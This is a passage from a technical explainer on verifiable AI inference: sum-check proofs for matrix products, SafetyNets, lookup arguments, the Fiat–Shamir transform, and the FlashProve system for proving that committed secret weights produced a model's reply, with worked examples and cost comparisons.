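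where k runs over the column numbers of A, here 0 and 1. This equation holds for every u and v in the field. Both sides match the entries of C and have no higher powers of u or v, and only one polynomial has these properties.

Changing one entry of a matrix changes its extension almost everywhere. The device with the altered weight returned 7 instead of 6 in the first row, which adds (1 − u)v to the extension. This is zero only if u = 1 or v = 0, which holds at 201 of the 10,201 possible points. The client can therefore test the whole matrix at one random point, much as it can test a few positions with Maverick's code.

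### One round by hand

Suppose the client draws u = 5 and v = 9. If the server returned the correct matrix, the client computes C(5, 9) = 12 from it. It then has to confirm that A(5, 0)B(0, 9) + A(5, 1)B(1, 9) is also 12. The sum has one variable, k, so sum-check takes one round:

1. The server sends the polynomial g(k) = A(5, k)B(k, 9), which is 60 + 13k + 81k² modulo 101.
2. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum. The values are 60 and 53, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101.
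3. The client draws a random challenge, say 7, and computes g(7) = 80 from the server's polynomial.
4. The client computes A(5, 7) = 37 and B(7, 9) = 24 from its own matrices. Their product is 888, which is 80 modulo 101, so it accepts.

Now suppose the server returned the altered output. Its extension at (5, 9) is 77. The true g fails step 2 because its two values add up to 12, so the server has to send another polynomial. It might choose 60 + 78k + 81k², whose values at 0 and 1, 60 and 17, add up to 77. At k = 7 this polynomial gives 30, but the client's own calculation still gives 80, so the client rejects.

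Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of k, so a false polynomial passes with probability at most 2/101. As with Freivalds' check, the server must not know the challenge in advance. If it knew the challenge would be 7, it could send 95 + 8k + 81k², which has the required sum of 77 and gives 80 at k = 7.

### One variable per round

With more columns, k has several binary digits, and each round replaces one of them with a random number. For example, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (2, 1, 1, 0) is 7. With k written as two digits, k₁ and k₂, the row's extension is 1 + 2k₁ + k₂ and the column's is 2 − k₁ − k₂.

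In the first round, the server multiplies the extensions, adds up the results for k₂ = 0 and k₂ = 1, and sends the polynomial 4 + 3k₁ − 4k₁². Its values at k₁ = 0 and k₁ = 1 are 4 and 3, which add up to 7 as claimed. The client draws the challenge 3, where the polynomial equals −23. The server now has to show that the sum over k₂, with k₁ fixed at 3, is −23.

In the second round, the server sends −7 − 8k₂ − k₂², whose values at 0 and 1, −7 and −16, add up to −23. The client draws the challenge 5, where the polynomial equals −72. It evaluates both extensions at (3, 5) itself, gets 12 and −6, and accepts because their product is −72.

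If the original claim is false, the server must send a false polynomial in the first round. The next claim is then false too, unless the challenge is a point where the false and true polynomials agree. The same applies in every round until the last, when the client computes the answer itself.

For n = 1,024, k has ten digits, so there are ten rounds. Each has an error of at most 2/p, where p is the size of the field, which makes 20/p in total. The random point (u, v) can also miss a wrong matrix. The difference between two extensions in 20 variables has total degree at most 20, and a non-zero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p, a result known as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. This adds at most another 20/p. In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the soundness error is therefore at most

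20/2⁶¹ + 20/2⁶¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### The work of proving one product

Thaler's server can compute the product by any method and then needs only about n² more operations for the proof. It computes A(u, k) and B(k, v) for every column number k, which takes roughly one pass through each matrix and produces two lists of n numbers. Each challenge then halves the length of both lists. In the four-number example, the challenge 3 turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (7, 8), because (1 − 3)·1 + 3·3 = 7 and (1 − 3)·2 + 3·4 = 8.

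*Lecture 5*, a set of slides on this protocol, gives measurements for two sizes of square matrix:

| Size | Computing the product | Extra time for the proof | Checking it | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.17 s | 0.03 s | 0.09 s | 264 bytes |
| 2,048 | 18.23 s | 0.13 s | 0.30 s | 288 bytes |

The last column leaves out the product itself. A client that wants the whole product is better off with Freivalds' check, which requires no extra work from the server and no rounds of messages. Sum-check is useful when the product is only a step towards something else, because the client then needs the product's extension at just one point. Thaler's example is finding the diameter of a graph, which can require many matrix products although the answer is a single number. The hidden layers of a neural network are similar.

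### From the last layer back to the first

At the end of sum-check, the client has to evaluate the extensions of both matrices. It can do this for the weights, but in a deep network the other matrix is usually the output of an earlier layer, which the client has never seen. SafetyNets has the server state the missing value and then prove it, working backwards:

1. The server sends the numbers that enter the final softmax, and the client computes the softmax itself. The client evaluates the extension of these numbers at a random point, which gives the first claim.
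2. Sum-check on the last linear layer reduces this claim to one value of the weights' extension and one value of the extension of the layer's input. The client computes the first, the server states the second, and the client checks their product.
3. The layer's input is the previous layer's output after the activation, or non-linear step. Another sum-check reduces the claim about the activation's output to a claim about its input.
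4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the claim concerns the batch that the client sent. The client evaluates that extension itself.

In the 2 by 2 example, suppose A were the output of an earlier layer. An honest server would state that A(5, 7) = 37, and the client would check that 37·24 is 80 modulo 101. The server with the false polynomial needs a product of 30, so it would have to state 77. This passes the check, but the server then has to prove a false claim about the earlier layer. The same happens at each layer before that, until the false claim is about the client's own data, where the server can no longer choose the value.

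The activations in SafetyNets square each number. They need their own sum-check because the extension of the squares is not the square of the extension. The list (2, 3), for example, has the extension 2 + t, and its squares, (4, 9), have the extension 4 + 5t. At t = 5, the extension of the squares is 29, but the square of the extension is 49. The correct value is a weighted sum of the squares, here (1 − t)·2² + t·3². For a whole batch, with Z as the activation's input and Y as its output, the sum is

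Y(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ I(u, i) I(v, j) Z(i, j)²,

where I is the extension of the identity matrix and supplies the weights. The polynomials in these rounds are cubic, because the weights contribute one power of each variable and the square contributes two.

### Why the network has to change

Sum-check needs low-degree polynomials, which rules out the usual activations. ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is zero on just over half of the field. A non-zero polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so the degree of ReLU modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 would exceed 10¹⁸. Max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch of an image, has a similar problem. SafetyNets instead uses sum pooling, which adds up the numbers in the patch and is therefore linear.

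Every number in the network must also fit in the field. Slalom and Maverick rescale the numbers after each layer, but rescaling involves division and rounding, which SafetyNets cannot express as low-degree polynomials, so its numbers keep growing. If the client multiplies the inputs by α and the weights by β before rounding them to integers, the first layer's outputs are too large by a factor of αβ. Squaring the outputs raises this factor to α²β², and the next layer's weights raise it to α²β³. After three linear layers the factor is α⁴β⁷, and after four it is α⁸β¹⁵.

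For a network with three linear layers, Ghodsi and colleagues found that the largest value was about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ when both factors were 16. This fits modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, which allows values up to about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. With both factors at 64, the largest value was 5.6 × 10²¹, which is too large. Their network with four linear layers needed the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. With ten linear layers, the weights alone would contribute β¹⁰²³, so even β = 2 would add 1,023 bits to every output. The method as published in 2017 therefore could not handle deep networks. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the conference where *SafetyNets* appeared, had asked about very large networks in a review that the conference put online.

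### Results in 2017

Ghodsi and colleagues tested two small networks. The first, for images of handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. The second, for speech sounds, had 1,845 inputs, three hidden layers of 2,000 numbers each, and 183 outputs, for a total of about 12 million weights. The table gives the networks' measured accuracy after conversion to integers.

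| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.37% |
| Digits on random backgrounds | 95.33% |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 74.3% |

Networks with squared activations did about as well as the same networks with ReLU, although training them required limiting the size of each update because squaring can make the gradients very large. The paper cites better results from methods that SafetyNets did not support or had not tried, although its abstract calls the accuracy of SafetyNets state of the art. The better results include an error of 0.45% on MNIST, compared with 0.63% for SafetyNets, and 18.5% on TIMIT from nine networks combined.

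The timing measurements used the speech network on an Intel Core i7-4600U, a laptop processor, with batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs. Checking was 8 to 82 times faster for the client than running the network. The client has to go through all the weights once per batch to evaluate their extensions, so checking saves more time on larger batches and would save little on a single input. Producing the proof added about 5% to the server's running time.

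SafetyNets gives a soundness error of 3b(n₀ + n₁ + … + n_L)/p, where b is the batch size and the n's are the widths of the layers, including the input. For the speech network with 2,048 inputs and the smaller prime, 2⁶¹ − 1, this is about 1 in 47 billion. The formula is very conservative because it uses the full width of each layer instead of the number of rounds. Counting rounds, as in the calculation for a single product, gives an error of at most 305/2⁶¹, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

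This bound does not rely on cryptographic assumptions or trusted hardware. It covers any change on the server that makes the final numbers wrong, including an altered weight, a skipped layer or a simpler model. The proof does not hide the inputs or the weights.

### Comparison with repeated Freivalds' checks

A client could also check the speech network with one Freivalds' check per layer and compute the activations itself. The table compares the two methods for a batch of 2,048 inputs.

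| | Freivalds' check on each layer | SafetyNets |
|---|---|---|
| Data beyond the inputs and outputs | about 49 megabytes | about 8 kilobytes |
| Extra work for the server | none | about 5% |
| Rounds of messages | 1 | 110 |
| Hidden activations | any that the client can compute | low-degree polynomials, such as squares |
| Result of a failed check | shows which inputs have wrong results | rejects the whole batch |

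The 49 megabytes are the outputs of the three hidden layers, about 12.3 million numbers at four bytes each. Ghodsi and colleagues report less than 8 kilobytes for SafetyNets, which agrees with a count of its messages. Counting the challenge, each round exchanges four numbers for a matrix product and five for an activation. The four products take 11 rounds each and the three activations take 22 each, for a total of 506 numbers, or 8,096 bytes at 16 bytes per number.

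The rounds must run one after another, because the client can reveal each challenge only after it has received that round's polynomial. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, 110 rounds take 1.1 seconds. The Fiat–Shamir transform would avoid the wait, but the soundness error would have to be much smaller because the server could retry in private.

The 5% overhead is relative to a slow baseline, since the server was already running the network in exact field arithmetic on a laptop processor. Tramèr and Boneh put the throughput of SafetyNets at no more than 1/200 of that of an SGX enclave running a network on its own, and the speed of an unprotected GPU at no less than 50 times the enclave's. They concluded that protocols of this kind save communication but require too much computation from the prover for Slalom, whose verifier and GPU share a server.

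### Sum-check since SafetyNets

Later systems remove the restriction to squares by adding lookup arguments, which prove that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The table can contain any function of a single number, such as an exponential, and similar tables can check the rounding when numbers are rescaled. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) combines lookups with the same matrix equation to prove the output of reward models, which score other language models' replies. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. When ranking pairs of replies, the integer versions agreed with the original models 93.5% to 99% of the time.

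The provider in Liao and colleagues' work also keeps its weights secret. It can do this with sum-check because the verifier needs only one value of each weight matrix's extension, which the provider can prove against a commitment instead of revealing the matrix. However, Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, describe the prover's work in sum-check as a bottleneck in practice and give three techniques that reduce the time and memory it takes.

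## FlashProve: proving that secret weights produced a reply

The client in SafetyNets ends each sum-check by evaluating the polynomial of the weights, so it needs its own copy of them. Slalom, Maverick and CommitLLM also need the weights to prepare a fingerprint or an encoded matrix. Customers of a closed model hold only a commitment to its weights, so the provider has to prove that those weights produced the reply.

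FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare and released in November 2026, can prove that secret weights produced a reply from a language model with 400 billion parameters. It is a zkSNARK, a short non-interactive proof that a computation was correct, which reveals nothing about its secret inputs. The secrets here are the weights and the model's intermediate values. The proof does not hide the model's architecture, according to 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese summary of the technical report. FlashProve is a research prototype, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "intermediate progress".

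### Committing to secret weights

An ordinary hash identifies the weights but doesn't help the verifier finish a sum-check. In the SafetyNets example, the client had to compute B(7, 9) = 24 from a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). When the weights are secret, the provider has to supply the value 24 and prove that it agrees with the commitment.

To prepare for this, FlashProve encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code and builds hash trees over the result (Solberg, 2026, in *Sable*). A Reed–Solomon code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at many points. The four weights above become f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³.

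Solberg's own system, Sable, uses the same ingredients for models with public weights. In simplified form, and modulo 101, its method for proving a value works as follows:

1. The provider commits to the values of f at many points, arranged in pairs x and −x.
2. The challenge 9 combines neighbouring coefficients into (1 − 9)·1 + 9·2 = 10 and (1 − 9)·3 + 9·4 = 12. The provider commits to the values of the shorter polynomial g(y) = 10 + 12y, where y stands for x².
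3. The challenge 7 combines these two coefficients into (1 − 7)·10 + 7·12 = 24, the value in question.
4. The verifier asks for a few random pairs and checks that each list follows from the one before. For example, f(2) = 49 and f(−2) = 78. Half their sum is 13 and a quarter of their difference is 18, so g(4) should be (1 − 9)·13 + 9·18 = 58, and it is.

Changing the last weight from 4 to 5 would change f at every point except zero, so the altered values would not match the commitment. As in Maverick, the code spreads a small change over many positions. If each random opening has at least a one in two chance of exposing a false value, the probability that 128 openings all miss it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

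Each opening reveals something about the weights. FlashProve therefore mixes random numbers into the encoding, but these protect the weights for only a limited number of openings. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches of proofs per commitment. With 24 requests in a batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which a single GPU would take almost five years to prove. Sable has no such protection, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

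Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes for the model in Anthropic's test. The client downloads about 6.5 megabytes once and can then check any number of proofs against it.

### Recording the run and proving each step

FlashProve produces its proofs after the reply is sent. Separate hardware repeats the run in integer arithmetic and records every matrix product, rounding step and non-linear function. The provider then proves that these steps follow from one another and use the committed weights. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports about 2,000 sum-checks in one run.

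The sum-checks handle the matrix products as in SafetyNets, and lookup tables replace the non-linear functions.

Sable and Lim and Yong's prototype both prove their lookups with methods based on LogUp, which compares two sums of fractions. Suppose a table contains the numbers 0 to 3 and a run looks up 2, 2 and 3. The provider states that it used the entry 2 twice and the entry 3 once, and the verifier checks at a random point X that

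1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3).

The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry that the run used. If the run had looked up 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(X − 5), and no term on the right could match it. When the table describes a function, the protocol first uses a random challenge to combine each input and its output into one number.

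The method fails if a run makes too many lookups. Modulo 101, looking up the false entry 5 101 times adds 101/(X − 5), which is zero, so the error disappears. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a run of the model Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime. FlashProve's field has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ elements, so a single run would not come near this limit.

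The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (unrelated to the checking system called Maverick), needs one more kind of proof because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a small router scores 128 experts for every token, and the model runs the highest-scoring one along with a shared expert that it always runs. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters.

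FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the proving work depends on the 17 billion active parameters. But the proof must also cover the router's choice. Otherwise, a provider could run the wrong expert and still prove that its arithmetic was correct. One way to prove this choice is to show that the winning score minus each of the other 127 is never negative. FlashProve does not reveal which expert won.

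The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, more than the test GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU a few layers at a time.

### A hash in place of live challenges

Live challenges like those in SafetyNets would require thousands of messages, because there are 2,000 sum-checks with several rounds each. The exchange would also convince only the client, since anyone else could suspect that the client had told the server its challenges beforehand.

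FlashProve instead uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, which takes each challenge from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. This turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later. The hash must also cover the commitment, the prompt and the reply. Otherwise, a provider could change them after seeing the challenge and choose a false claim to fit it.

When the challenge comes from a hash, a dishonest provider can retry in private until it gets one it can pass, as with sampled audits. In the SafetyNets example, a false polynomial could pass for at most two of the 101 possible challenges. A live verifier gives the provider one attempt, but with a hash the provider can keep trying different false polynomials, and it needs about 50 attempts to succeed if it chooses them well.

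A much larger field makes the search longer, but a field that is ample for a live verifier may still be too small. With 2⁶⁴ elements and polynomials of degree three, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 3/2⁶⁴, so a provider that computed a trillion hashes per second would need about 70 days to succeed. Such systems can solve this problem by drawing their challenges from an extension field, as described for Freivalds' check. FlashProve targets 128-bit security, which means a forgery should take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at the same rate.

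A provider can also retry each round separately. If a protocol needs two lucky challenges in a row, each with probability one in a thousand, a prover with a live verifier succeeds once in a million attempts. When a hash generates the challenges, the prover can search for the first lucky one, keep it and then search for the second, which takes about 2,000 attempts in total. Security proofs therefore bound the error of each round separately. For Sable, Solberg gives a bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, which includes the effect of a small computational puzzle that slows each attempt.

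Soundness in this form holds only against provers with bounded computing power. There are so many possible 19-megabyte proofs that some would almost certainly pass verification for a false claim, and security depends on nobody being able to find one. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one by trying them all, and could also find two sets of weights with the same commitment. Freivalds' check and SafetyNets, with live challenges, remain sound even against such a prover.

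The usual security proofs also treat the hash as a perfectly random function, although it is a short public program. In 2025, cryptographers showed that replacing live challenges with a hash can fail for some proof systems.

FlashProve relies on the BLAKE2 hash function and uses no elliptic curves, so its designers expect it to withstand quantum computers, but this also makes its proofs large. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists proofs of less than 200 kilobytes, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, for zkLLM, an earlier system that uses elliptic curves. Lim and Yong also commit to weights with an elliptic curve, but their prototype adds no masking, so its proofs may reveal information about the weights.

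### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's AI model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, including the code. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main properties, completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, in the proof-checking language Lean. The proofs take up close to 400 megabytes, which is most of the repository.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two verifiers in the release. One is a slow program written in Lean, which the team proved accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ for everyday use and has no such proof. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that they behave the same way but does not rule out a rare input on which they differ. Anyone who needs the stronger guarantee can run the Lean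 program.

The proving software has no formal proof either. A bug could make an honest provider fail or leak secrets, but it could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim. The zero-knowledge theorem covers only requests proved one at a time, but the main speed measurements come from batches. For a provider with secret weights, this is the more important gap.

Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not describe exactly the same system. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to read the definitions to see whether they describe the intended model and check.

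### Speed, proof size and verification

Anthropic tested FlashProve on one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores, using a publicly available 4-bit version of Llama 4. Each request filled a 1,024-token window. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speeds from the project's performance guide, and the times below are calculated from those speeds.

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time per batch | Time per request |
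|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111 | 221 to 226 s | 9 s |
| 64 | 123 | about 530 s | 8 s |

Batching helps because all the requests in a batch share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. The guide describes batches of 64 as unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, so 24 is the practical batch size.

凤凰网 compares this with VerInf, an earlier system that proved a run of the same model. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof. Checking the proof took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores. FlashProve proved tokens more than 5,000 times as fast, but part of that gain comes from the H100, a much faster machine.

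A FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes. Verifying it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds on a single thread, which is why published times differ. 杨 gives 17 seconds for an ordinary home processor, but 21 is the safer figure for a computer with few cores. The small difference suggests that only about a fifth of the work runs in parallel, so an auditor with many proofs would do better to check one on each thread, if the computer has enough memory.

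### What one proof checks

By default, a proof checks only the token right after the 1,024-token window, showing that the committed model gave it the highest score. The rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, since the model has to process all of them to choose the next. The GPU therefore handles one checked token every nine seconds.

As with *DiFR*, one correct token is weak evidence about which model ran. An attacker could also leave the first token unchanged and alter a later one. Checking a 300-token reply this way would require 300 proofs from the provider.

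An optional setting can check every token of a stored reply with one proof, because a single pass over the finished text gives the model's scores at every position. This setting took no measurable extra time compared with the default, and the GPU handled 39.1 reply tokens per second. However, Solberg notes that the test for each token is looser than requiring the highest score. An attacker could therefore replace a token with another that also passes.

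The test has to be looser because the integer model and the original sometimes rank different tokens first. On two sets of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At the lower rate, and if the differences were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest 100-token replies would match at every position. The models may differ less often on text the model wrote itself, which is usually easier for it to predict.

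### Seventy to 95 times what?

Anthropic says proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, but accounts of the test differ on the baseline. Constantin compares proving with running the model normally, while 凤凰网 and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, specify prefill, the single pass in which a model reads its input, which excludes the slower work of generating a reply.

For the baseline, Anthropic ran an 8-bit version of Llama 4 on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used inference program, and calculated the time per GPU. Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long as prefill. At the heaviest load tested, proving took about 94 times as long.

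Using prefill as the baseline makes proving look slower by comparison, because prefill is the fastest part of ordinary inference. Karvonen and colleagues found that reading a token is typically three to five times as fast as generating one. If half of a 1,024-token window were the reply, ordinary service would take two to three times as long as prefill alone, and the overhead would fall from 72 to between 24 and 36. This lower figure assumes that one proof covers the whole reply. With the default setting, the provider would need a separate proof for each reply token, and the overhead would be hundreds of times higher.

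Solberg reports that with Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference, measured against Sable's own integer inference program. A slower baseline makes the overhead look smaller, so comparing this ratio with FlashProve's doesn't show which system is more efficient. Proving time per token and per active parameter is a better comparison, and it is about the same for FlashProve and for Sable's proofs of models without experts.

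### Context, decoding and arithmetic

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, which is a page or two of text. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, so the prototype cannot cover a long conversation or a coding agent's work on a large project.

It also does not check random sampling, which most chat services use to choose tokens. A reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply, so removing a final warning, for example, would go undetected.

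The difference between floating-point and integer arithmetic is harder to avoid. In one of Anthropic's examples, the ordinary floating-point model recommends boiling something for seven minutes, while the integer model recommends eight. If such a reply fails the check, the client cannot immediately tell whether someone altered it or the two models disagreed. Song points out that an honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof, and that this failure reveals a little about the model's hidden values.

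A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to its customers, which is Solberg's approach. Sable then proves every token, where the reply stops and any random choices, for up to 16,384 tokens. The integer model is slightly worse than the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.3% higher than the original's, and the two models had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'.

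Song instead proposes to keep the ordinary floating-point model and prove a random sample of its computation, with a tolerance for rounding. The default settings allow just under half of the computation to be wrong. They should catch a provider that substitutes a smaller model, but could miss a single altered layer.

Proving a reply only after sending it limits what any of these systems can prevent. The user may act on a tampered reply before the proof arrives, and the proof cannot undo a leak if an attacker has already sent information out through a reply.

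### The range of proof costs in 2026

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from smaller models with the same two main tools, sum-check and lookups. Lim and Yong built their sampling prototype on the DeepProve software. DeepProve checks the finished sequence of tokens because proving each generation step separately would make the proof grow much faster with the length of the text.

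| System | Model | Tokens per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | 17 to 21 s |

The speeds were measured on different hardware and count different things. DeepProve's figures are for replies in which it checks every token, so the closest figure for FlashProve is 39 reply tokens per second. That is still 27 times DeepProve's speed on Gemma 3, even though FlashProve's model is far larger. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's speed to 31 tokens per second by spreading the work over several machines.

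Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes and costs 6.4 cents to produce at public GPU prices. That price may be acceptable for an occasional audit or an important decision. For everyday traffic, proving only a sample of runs is cheaper, and when the weights are public, a check like Maverick's requires no proof.

### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the committed weights, run on the given input in the stated integer arithmetic, produced the tokens that the proof checks. Checking the proof therefore detects any tampering with the run, such as an altered weight, a skipped layer, a cheaper model or a wrong expert, as long as it changes a checked token enough to fail the test. It also detects changes that a router makes to the prompt or to a checked token, provided the client compares the proof with the prompt it sent and the reply it received. If the provider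 adds hidden instructions to the prompt, the client needs to know them to make this comparison.

The proof does not show where the weights came from. An evaluator may have tested one version of a model while the provider committed to another. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a main use of verifiable inference is finding out whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested. This requires the evaluation and the later replies to refer to the same commitment.

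South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) supplied the first half of that link with a method for proving that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a public test. A customer could then check that the commitment in the test result matches the one in each reply. With FlashProve, renewing a commitment produces a different one even if the weights are unchanged, because the encoding contains new random numbers. The provider would then have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or have the evaluator confirm it.

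Matching commitments do not show that a model is safe, because any backdoor already in the weights is part of the committed model. A model's declared size can also be misleading, even when the proof is valid.

Anthropic suggests that proofs could also document a search that found nothing. For instance, before releasing a software update, a developer could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens to look for flaws in the update and had reported none. This would show the search took place, but the update could still have flaws that the model missed.

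Regulators could use the proofs to check that a company's chips were running approved models, for example under an agreement to slow the development of more powerful AI. The proofs would verify the inference the company reported, but could not rule out that it was training another model at the same time.
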